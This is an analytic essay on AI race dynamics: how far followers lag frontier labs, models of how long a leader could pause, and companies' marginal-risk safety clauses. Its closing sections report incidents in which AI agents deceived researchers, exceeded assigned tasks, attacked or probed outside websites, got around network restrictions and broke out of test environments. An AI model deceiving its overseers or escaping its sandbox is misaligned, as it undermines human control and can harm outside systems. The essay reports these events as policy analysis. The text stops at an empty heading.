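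Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it working. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets almost three times as much compute from each gigabyte, which gives it roughly 200 times as much total compute. By 2028, Epoch expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much memory and get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which would reduce its total advantage to roughly 100-fold.

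Chinese developers use Western chips as well as Huawei's. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, they prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented. In November 2026 Washington announced further restrictions on their access to Western chips. American followers such as Meta face no such restrictions.

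Leaders also have training material that rivals never see. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with built-in scoring. A follower that distils Claude gets Claude's answers, but not the tasks or the scoring.

Engineering experience is hard to gain without running large training jobs. As models grow, the signals they learn from can explode or vanish, memory runs out, and training can become too slow to finish. Patel and Han argue that much of the research on model design has aimed to ease these limits. Even a published method can help the leader more than followers, because many methods are useful only at large scale. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented figures for mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of a model at a time. It might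 barely improve the efficiency of a run of 10²⁰ operations but make one of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A lab that can run only small experiments could easily discard such an idea.

### Cheaper training helps both sides

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues worked out what this does to a race, adapting an argument that Tucker and others made about data in 2020. They write a model's performance p as

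p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Either kind of progress has an access effect, because more developers can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, because each developer gets more from the same budget. A follower thus reaches the leader's old level just as the leader uses the same gains to move on.

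If this were the only route, the follower's lag in years would be ln R / ln g, where R is the leader's training compute divided by the follower's, and g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. This assumes that both budgets stay constant and that everyone benefits from each improvement immediately.

| Efficiency gain per year | Lag if the leader uses 3 times the compute | Lag if the leader uses 10 times the compute |
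|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 months | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 7 months | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 3 months | 7 months |

Faster progress shortens the lag, yet the leader still has three or ten times as much compute as before.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would lag by 15 months, roughly double the measured lag or more. Either followers receive a lot by other routes, or their training runs are closer in size to the leaders' than their total budgets are.

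A third possibility is that the compute needed to reach old capability levels falls much faster than the frontier advances. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a 60-fold annual gain in efficiency, which would give almost exactly the measured lag. One commenter objected that the result depends on including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute, so anyone who matched those models later would look unusually efficient.

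Pilz and colleagues note that leaders have increased their spending faster than others, which widens their lead. Followers narrow the gap where performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for recognising handwritten digits in the early 2000s, when classifiers passed 99 percent accuracy. Similarly, if a dangerous skill needs only a certain level of performance, the leader will probably reach that level first, but its further progress won't stop others from reaching it too.

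### Algorithms and compute in late 2026

Compute now seems to be a weaker barrier to training a single frontier model than many outsiders assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) released the company's record of pretraining loss and wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single run.

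Even Horinger could manage a run of that size. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. The site would need about five weeks for 10²⁶ operations if its chips reached 40 percent of their peak, and about ten weeks at 20 percent. A follower with the leader's recipe would therefore have enough compute to use it.

Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A chip shortage therefore slows a follower's own discoveries much more than it limits the follower's use of someone else's. As a result, departing employees and leaked documents become more valuable to followers, and the leader's advantage depends more on keeping secrets.

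In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer backslashN (2026) worries about what this means for Plan A, a proposed agreement to make algorithmic progress public. Publication is supposed to be safe because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit the published advances, but that reasoning fails if smaller clusters are enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. Nesov estimates that matching Fable 5 would take about 10²⁶ operations even with the latest efficiency gains.

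### Whether secrecy works

Leading labs now publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost none of these details about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected this secrecy to concentrate algorithmic advances in the leading labs, so that other developers would get them only through leaks or independent rediscovery.

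Secrecy has not visibly lengthened followers' lag, which is shorter now than it was for GPT-4. But followers have also had more money, better open models to build on and stronger rival models to distil, so they might be even closer if the leaders had kept publishing.

Withholding a model should work better than withholding a paper, because rivals can't distil a model they can't query and may not know what it can do. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Until the stronger model is released, competitors can gain that advantage only through theft, leaks or departing staff.

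But the same papers and job changes also spread safety techniques, and companies need to share some information if they are to limit development together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in November 2026 as part of a proposal for common limits on development, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Rivals can tell from these figures how good the two companies' base models are, but not how to build them.

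## How long a leader could stop before being overtaken

A leader six months ahead could probably stop for more than six months before being overtaken, because followers would have nothing new from it to copy. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, puts the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months. It estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted.

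That year is the catch-up time. Gan built a model around it, useful mainly for working out what has to be true for the one-year estimate to be right. The model can also calculate what happens if the leader slows down instead of stopping, or if everyone's chip supply keeps growing in the meantime.

### Why a halt buys more time than the lead suggests

In Gan's model the follower gains capability in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month. Diffusion adds a share δ of the gap G, since there is more to copy from a leader that is far ahead. The follower's speed is therefore a + δG, and once the leader stops, the gap closes at that speed:

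dG/dt = −(a + δG)

If the gap was G₀ at the moment of the halt, then t months later it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)·e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when this reaches zero, which takes

T* = (1/δ)·ln(1 + u), where u = δG₀/a

The quantity u is the ratio of what the follower gains from the leader through diffusion to what it gains from its own research, measured when the leader halts. If u is 4, the follower is gaining four times as much from the leader as from its own research.

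To compare T* with the lead, suppose the follower was keeping pace before the halt. It was moving at a + δG₀, so it was G₀/(a + δG₀) months behind, which Gan calls the raw lead. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead leaves a formula that depends only on u:

T*/raw lead = (1 + u)·ln(1 + u)/u

If the follower copies nothing, u is zero and the ratio is 1, so a leader with a six-month lead can halt for six months before being overtaken. The ratio rises as the follower copies more, and it has no upper limit.

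Gan then works backwards, using the formula to calculate how much copying there must be if the catch-up time is 12 months and the raw lead is 4 to 8 months.

| Raw lead | Catch-up time divided by raw lead | u | Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |

In the middle row, capability can be measured in points, with each side gaining one point a month before the halt and the leader six points ahead. About 0.8 of the follower's monthly point comes from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. The follower closes 2.5 points of the gap in the first three months after the leader halts, but only 0.7 in the last three months before it catches up, because by then there is almost nothing left to copy and it has slowed to about a fifth of its old speed. The follower takes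 twelve months to reach the leader's position at the halt, compared with six if the leader had carried on.

In a fuller version of the model, progress accelerates as AI takes over more of the research. With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

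A leader that keeps moving at some lower speed ν adds to the gap while the follower eats into it:

dG/dt = ν − a − δG

The gap settles where these forces balance, at G* = (ν − a)/δ. If the leader's speed, ν, is at least as large as the speed of the follower's own research, a, the gap never falls to zero and the leader keeps its lead. If ν is smaller than a, the follower eventually overtakes, unless the leader finishes first. Since a can be far below the follower's current speed, the leader may keep its lead even while moving more slowly than the follower. In the example with points, the leader could slow to about a fifth of full speed without ever losing its place.

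If the leader slows below the follower's initial speed, a + δG₀, however, the gap shrinks, and the follower would catch up sooner if the leader later had to stop altogether. Suppose the leader in the example goes at half speed. After a year, its lead has fallen from six points to three, and the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight. Once the gap settles, the catch-up time is (1/δ)·ln(ν/a), or just under seven months. A leader that expects the most dangerous period to come later therefore gives up some of the time it could stop for then by slowing down now.

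The fuller model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader puts half its compute into capability research and gets through the period in 18 months. To be sure of staying ahead, it needs to keep only about 0.86 percent of its compute on that research.

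That figure is so low partly because Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so quadrupling compute only doubles the speed. The other reason is that, in the calibration, the follower's own research runs at about 13.1 percent of the leader's full pace at the same capability. Squaring 0.131 gives about 0.017, so the leader can match the follower's own research with 1.7 percent of its usual research compute. At a research share of 0.5 percent, the leader loses its lead after about 20 months.

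A leader at the bare minimum also has no margin. At 0.85 percent, the takeoff period lengthens to 47 months, and the follower catches up just as the leader finishes.

### Growing compute shortens the time

Suppose instead that both countries pause, and the follower later resumes in secret. Gan calculates that the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two, even though neither country has improved its models in the meantime and the gap between them looks unchanged.

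This happens because both sides keep installing chips during the pause. In the model, compute doubles every six months, so research speed at any given capability doubles every year. A follower that breaks the pause after one year does its own research twice as fast as it could have at the start, and after two years four times as fast. Diffusion does not depend on compute in the model, so it stays the same. Replacing a with 2a and 4a in the simple formula gives 8.2 and 5.1 months, close to the results of the full calculation. Takeoff speed hardly matters. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the figure after two years is 5.80 months.

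Gan uses this shrinking window to estimate how long a treaty could last, but it matters for any long pause. A leader that judged its safety by the capability gap would overestimate how long it could stop.

A follower that copies less and researches more leaves the leader less time from the start. Gan holds the six-month lag fixed and varies how the follower keeps pace. The second column below gives the share of the leader's compute that would produce the follower's own research speed.

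| Follower's progress from diffusion | Own research, as a share of the leader's compute | Catch-up time at the start | After 12 months of pause | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.7% | 12.0 months | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 61% | 7% | 9.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 41% | 18% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 0% | 50% | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 0% | 100% | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The last row describes a rival that has as many chips as the leader but trails by six months for some other reason. The leader could stop for barely a third as long against this rival as against the heavily dependent follower.

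A leader that is overtaken can still win the race. In one of Gan's runs, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower keeps advancing. The follower passes the leader, but the leader still completes the takeoff first, at month 39.6, because by month 36 it has 64 times the compute it started with and the follower has nobody to copy once it is in front. A temporary lead then matters only if a country can do something decisive with it, for instance in cyberwar, before either side completes the takeoff.

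I would not take much comfort from that run either, were I the leader.

It squeezes 18 months of progress into less than four months. The AI Futures Project warns that compute left over from a long pause could cause a very fast takeoff once the pause ends. In Gan's model, speed is dangerous only because it leaves less time for safety research, so the model may make long pauses look better than they are.

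### When the danger ends

The value of a pause depends on what happens to the danger while the leader waits. Gan writes the monthly hazard of a catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, as

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

Here F is capability, h is the state hazard of having models at that level in use, k is the step hazard of moving up, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the ordinary rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts every later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been. A leader that pauses can increase S faster by moving its capability researchers' compute into safety. The follower has its own version of the formula and is assumed to accumulate safety knowledge at half the leader's ordinary rate.

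The paper uses two rules for when the danger ends. Under the main rule, neither country is dangerous once either completes the takeoff. Under the alternative, each country remains dangerous until it completes its own. The table gives the chance of a global catastrophe under both rules and the shortest catch-up time the leader has at any point on the way.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Part of that caused by the follower | Danger ends when both have finished | Shortest catch-up time |
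|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13 | 99% | 9.9 months |
| Pauses for 12 months, compute to safety | 29% | 10 | 94% | 0 |
| Pauses for 12 months, compute to customers | 71% | 18 | 96% | 0 |
| Obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47 | 99% | 1.5 |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 36 | 97% | 3.9 |
| Spends 25% on safety, taken from customers | 57% | 16 | 99% | 9.9 |
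| Spends 5% on capability research, 25% on safety | 41% | 31 | 86% | 4.5 |
| Spends 0.85% on capability research, 25% on safety | 67% | 64 | 67% | 0 |

A 12-month pause devoted to safety reduces risk by 51 percentage points under the main rule and by five under the alternative. Under the alternative, the follower still has to go through its own takeoff, with poor safety knowledge, after the leader has finished. For the same reason, a joint 24-month pause leaves risk at 7 percent under the main rule and 79 percent under the alternative.

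If the danger lasts until both countries have finished, the risk depends heavily on how much the follower learns from the leader about safety. When the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk after a 12-month pause falls from 94 to 47 percent. Without a pause, the same sharing lowers it only from 99 to 94 percent. The pause gives the leader time to make safety progress and sharing passes that progress to the follower, and in these runs neither lowers the risk much alone.

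Neither rule is fully convincing. Gan suggests that the first country to finish could end the other's danger, for example through a defensive intervention, but calls this an assumption, not a result. Gan's companion paper on competing labs gives a gentler reason why danger might end at completion, which is that an AI of that quality, if still under control, could help align its successors. That explains why a country's own danger might end, but not why its rival's would. A country able to shut down a rival's AI programme would also have the kind of unchecked power that raises concerns about concentration of power. The alternative rule is probably too bleak, though, since it assumes the winner can't help or defend anyone.

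The risk levels also depend on an unmeasured starting figure. The AI Futures Project supplied the 75 percent chance of disaster at full speed "for the sake of example". With a starting figure of 25 percent, a race between the two countries carries a 28 percent risk. The lone pause is less effective if takeoff is slower. With a 36-month takeoff, the best 12-month pause starts in month 15 and leaves a 49 percent risk.

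Under the main rule, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a risk of 27 percent, only slightly lower than the 29 percent for a leader that pauses alone. The advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer. A 36-month joint pause lowers the risk to 2.3 percent, but a leader that paused alone for that long would be overtaken.

### Limits on the leader that help the follower

A monthly risk ceiling lowers the leader's own risk but raises global risk, as the opening comparison showed. Letting the leader use only models of a certain age for AI research has the same effect. The leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe, excluding the follower, falls from 75 to 68 percent, while the global chance rises from 80 to 87 percent.

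Like the ceiling, the rule on older models delays the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff. The follower contributes 13 points of the risk in a race, 47 under the ceiling and 36 under this rule. Fixing the research share at 5 percent spreads the delay over the whole takeoff, and cuts the global risk to 41 percent when a quarter of compute goes to safety.

Even with such a fixed share, slower isn't always better. According to Gan, American labs that coordinated among themselves but ignored foreign rivals would choose a research share of 0.06 percent, resulting in a domestic risk of only 6 percent. But the follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months.

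These results depend heavily on the rule for when danger ends. If both countries must finish before the danger ends, the risk ceiling leaves global risk at 99 percent, the same as in a race, and the rule on older models lowers it slightly. The harm came from delaying the point at which the leader finishes and everyone becomes safe, and when both must finish, there is no such point. The ranking of the policies also changes, with a 0.85 percent research share going from clearly worse than a 5 percent share to the best option in the table. So the paper gives a good reason to test any limit on leaders against a racing follower, but it doesn't reliably rank the limits.

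The AI Futures Project prefers the timing that does badly here. It wants most of the slowdown late, when the risk from haste is greatest and strong models can help with safety research, and it considers a cap on assessed risk the best long-run system. Gan simulates a rigid cap, but under the project's proposal the government would relax the cap if China sped up, and the United States would accelerate again if Chinese dominance became imminent. The group concedes that spending more time at lower capability levels might be better while American labs are easy to steal from. The disagreement is mostly about whether a government would notice the follower catching up and react within a few months.

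In theory, limits on the follower avoid the problem. When the catch-up time is twice the raw lead, cutting either the follower's own research or the diffusion rate by 10 percent adds about 0.6 months. In Gan's full model, halving the diffusion rate, a stand-in for better security around algorithms, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. If the leader uses all the extra time to pause, the global risk falls from 29 to 18 percent under the main rule. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, a stand-in for chip controls, gives a catch-up time of 13.5 months and a global risk of 24 percent. Gan does not model what either policy would cost or whether it could work.

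### What the year rests on

The analysis above assumes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. The lag is reasonably well supported. General capability tests suggest five to eight months, and in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire cites a joint American and British assessment that puts Kimi K3 about six months behind in hacking. The AI Futures Project's older *Why America Wins* predicted that China would be 3 to 6 months behind.

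The 12-month estimate has much less support. The AI Futures Project argues in a single sentence that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America, so China would slow down without them. The group gives no calculation and says that it put its proposals together in "the better part of a week". Gan takes the 12-month estimate as given and deduces that diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress, so citing that share as evidence for the estimate would be circular. Gan states that the share is implied by the model, not measured.

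Nobody seems to have directly measured how much of any given non-American release derives from the public capabilities of American models. In *America First*, mtslive lists this among the AI statistics worth having. If the share is high, mtslive suggests, the United States might get nearly as much from slowing down alone as from a global agreement, and much sooner.

Two pieces of indirect evidence suggest a lower share, and so less time before a leader that stopped would be overtaken. If the large gains come from reinforcement learning, as Beren argues, Chinese labs would keep much of their speed without new American models to copy. Beren adds that training on another model's answers at this stage is harmful. These points cover only part of what Gan calls diffusion, which also includes papers, hires and stolen secrets.

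Compute is the other reason to doubt the one-year estimate. An 81 percent diffusion share implies that the follower's own research is worth only 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. *Why America Wins* used an American compute advantage of about five to one. A follower with a fifth of the leader's compute, used equally well, would catch up in about 7.6 months, according to the closest row of Gan's table. China's compute is split among many companies, and its shortage of advanced chips may have grown since, which would lengthen the catch-up time. Seven to 12 months seems a fairer estimate than one year.

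However, if American leaders had stopped at Mythos Preview, Chinese labs should have taken longer to match it than the maximum of about a year in scaling01's projection. The trends behind that projection include whatever the Chinese labs were getting from the American leaders.

The model also treats the follower's effort as fixed. A government that saw its rival stop might spend heavily to overtake it, or might slow down too, which the AI Futures Project thinks possible for China. The model's smooth rate of diffusion also cannot represent the theft of a finished AI system, which would end the lead at once. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against foreign states. It argues that slowing down while rapidly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead at the most dangerous levels of capability than racing would.

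These estimates all assume that the whole United States halts. A single company that stopped alone would have much less time, because its closest rivals are other American companies with plenty of chips. Meta's Muse Spark, for instance, trailed by only about two months. If half of such a follower's progress comes from diffusion, u is 1 and the catch-up time is about 1.4 times the lag, so a company with a two-month lead could expect to keep it for less than three months.

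## The argument that one leader's restraint changes nothing

If a company that stops alone keeps its lead for less than three months, its managers can fairly ask why they should stop at all. The case against stopping, sometimes called the replacement argument, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Other developers will soon reach the same capability.
2. They will be no more careful with it.
3. The delay in between is worth nothing.
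4. A careful developer that holds back loses its influence over the others.
5. So a careful developer should not hold back.

If all four premises hold, restraint does no good and some harm. If the company loses no influence by holding back, restraint is pointless but harmless. If the delay has some value, the company has to weigh it against the lost influence, so the conclusion no longer follows automatically.

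### Testing the premises

The claim that others will soon catch up with the leader has the most support. Meta has trailed the frontier by about two months, and the best open-weight models have trailed it by five to eight. But rivals would take longer than that to catch a leader that had stopped, because they would have nothing new to copy from it.

Even if a rival's dangerous model would have appeared anyway, a leader that releases a safer one often adds to the rival's model rather than replacing it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI policy brief, gives the example of a model with a 1 percent chance of escaping human control. A second such model could double that chance, and escaped models might make each other more dangerous. By contrast, a terrorist who needs help from only one model gains less from a second, so the replacement argument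 is stronger for misuse than for loss of control.

The claim that rivals will be no more careful has less support. Anthropic relies on it when warning against a lone pause, but concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Companies are also poor judges of each other's care. Williams and colleagues point out that developers keep some safeguards secret, that a model's behaviour doesn't reveal everything its developer did before release, and that a company may be biased towards overrating its own precautions. Several companies can therefore each believe that they are more careful than the others.

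The value of the delay depends on what people do with it. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause devoted to safety research lowered the risk under both rules for when the danger ends. The delay is unlikely to have no value at all. A company that expects to do a lot of good with a few months in the lead should also expect safety researchers to do some good with a few extra months.

The claim about influence is plausible for a long halt, since a company needs revenue and strong models to do the most relevant safety research, but it is weaker for a short one. Anthropic's models were behind OpenAI's GPT-4 when it published its safety framework in 2023. Even so, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic's announcement of its rewritten policy (2026).

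### When every developer reasons this way

Suppose five companies could each build a dangerous model this year, and all five would prefer that nobody did. Each expects at least one of the others to build it anyway, so all five do. Their predictions are correct, but only because every company accepted the argument that its own restraint would change nothing.

Whether the companies can stop racing depends on what each would do if the others held back. If each would also hold back, they are racing only because they expect the others to race, and visible restraint by one company could change that expectation. If each would instead try to take the market for itself, one company's restraint won't help, and somebody has to enforce a common rule.

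Restraint can also matter when rivals are likely, but not certain, to go ahead. Suppose the leader holds back, and each of four rivals independently has a 50 percent chance of doing the same. The chance that nobody builds the model is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If the leader's example raises each rival's chance of holding back to 70 percent, the chance that nobody builds it rises to 24 percent, and at 90 percent it rises to 66 percent. If the leader goes ahead, that chance is zero. These numbers are invented, and real companies watch each other closely, so their decisions would not be independent.

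### How the argument entered Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's safety policy made some allowance for rivals from the start, and Williams and colleagues trace how that allowance grew. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards whenever another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate.

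Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's announcement gives three reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** The company often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.
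- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on safety and had come to put competitiveness and growth first.
- **Safeguards that one company can't build.** The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and as likely to need help from the national security community.

Two of these reasons would normally favour waiting, because a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous, or can't protect it from thieves, has grounds to stop. They support continuing only if, as the policy claims, a lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic was also preparing for a problem it expected but did not yet have, since it reports that it had put its existing safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in place on its own and at reasonable cost.

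Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some firm commitments with public goals that the company calls nonbinding, and requires a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs, explain how much the comparison affected the decision, and list what the company did to warn the public and governments. If the comparison was a major factor, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report.

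Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then delay until it matched their precautions. This second commitment doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless or has precautions that nobody can check. A real company will probably have rivals close behind, at least one of them hard to assess, and the policy requires no delay in that case.

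However, in April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to its policy saying that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026), and in November it delayed training its next frontier model.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the rewrite as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth much. thezvi sums up one worry as "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The replacement argument could spread this way, with each company citing the previous one to drop its commitments.

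Anthropic's defence is that realistic commitments are better than ones it might be unable to keep. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure is worth little. But Anthropic could have kept this promise until a careless rival created such pressure, because the exception it added in 2024 already covered that case.

### Clauses that let a company match weaker rivals

Other developers besides Anthropic have written such exceptions. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these considered marginal risk relative to competitors' models, some more explicitly than others.

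| Company and version | What the company compares | What it may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | A rival that passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and lobbying for regulation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's highly capable model without comparable safeguards | Lower its own if overall risk does not rise meaningfully, say so publicly, and stay more protective than the rival |
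| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models of similar capability with weaker security | Adjust its own security levels |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether the harm would occur without this particular model | Treat the model as below its critical threshold if it would |
| Microsoft and Amazon, February 2025 | What a model adds to tools already available | Take this into account when judging the model's risk |

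These clauses have a sensible purpose, because a safeguard that users can avoid by switching to a competitor costs money and may protect nobody. But companies in other industries can rarely rely on this reasoning. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures on the grounds that a competitor had killed more people.

A company that invokes such a clause has to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not add meaningfully to the total risk. All of this is hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not say for certain whether the model had passed a threshold, even though it knew far more about that model than about any other company's.

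Even with perfect information, total misuse risk stays the same only if people who want to do harm know about the less guarded model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions, especially the last, because models with different strengths can be more dangerous in combination. The reasoning is even weaker for accidents, such as harmful medical advice, because every additional user of a poorly guarded model is at risk.

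### How small steps add up

Suppose five companies each sell a model that could help a terrorist, and the chance of an attack is 5 percent a year as long as at least one of these models is on sale. Withdrawing just one model would not change that chance, so each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. The reported risks then add up to zero, even though the chance of an attack is still 5 percent a year.

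Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without the exposure at that mine. Some jurisdictions hold all five operators liable anyway.

A marginal-risk test also depends on the order in which the companies release. It attributes the whole 5 percent to the first company and none to the other four, so it mostly restrains the leader. But Anthropic's old clause also counted rivals that were "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. If a rival is two months behind, the leader can claim responsibility for only two months of risk, or about 0.8 percentage points. The leader could still avoid all of that risk by waiting.

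Risk can also build up when each step adds a little. Let R₀ be the annual risk at the start, and suppose that each new release or weakened safeguard may raise the current total by a share m. After n steps the risk is

Rₙ = R₀(1 + m)ⁿ

The table starts from an invented risk of 1 percent a year.

| Increase allowed at each step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
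| 10% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 6.2% | 38% |

Ten companies each taking two steps a year would reach the last column in one year. No company breaks the rule, because each compares its step with a world that already includes the other companies' steps. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. A fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2023, would avoid it. If the total could never rise more than 10 percent above its starting point, only the first 10 percent step would be allowed.

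Safeguards can also fall all at once. Suppose four companies have safeguards worth 90, 85, 80 and 75 on some scale, and a fifth releases an equally capable model with safeguards worth 40. Under a clause like OpenAI's, each of the four could drop to 41 and still be more protective than the fifth. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully is supposed to prevent this, but each of the four would judge only its own contribution.

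### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Beaumont calls the decision a delay and Gangwar a cancellation, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports only that the company chose not to release the model.

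OpenAI gave up less than the headlines suggested, because it withheld an improvement to a product it was already selling. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other GPT-6 models the week before. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons for caution as well. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

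OpenAI's halts in training are better evidence of restraint. It first stopped some training in the summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, then resumed part of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much compute as the work being monitored.

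The company did this under financial pressure. Its quarterly revenue had grown to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and investors wanted it to catch up with Anthropic. Some online commenters suspected that a safety pause could disguise a training run that had gone badly, a suspicion outsiders would find hard to disprove.

OpenAI halted training a second time on 25 September, after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. President Trump, meanwhile, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not restart the run in which an agent had got around network restrictions five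 days earlier, and would begin a new one with more safety measures.

According to 北京商报, OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training after its own models broke out of test environments. Its chief executive had also called publicly for a slowdown, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea. These steps count against the claim that rivals are always less careful, but they don't show that OpenAI's restraint caused Anthropic's. Both companies had had frightening incidents of their own, which would explain their caution just as well.

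### Nineteen days without Fable 5

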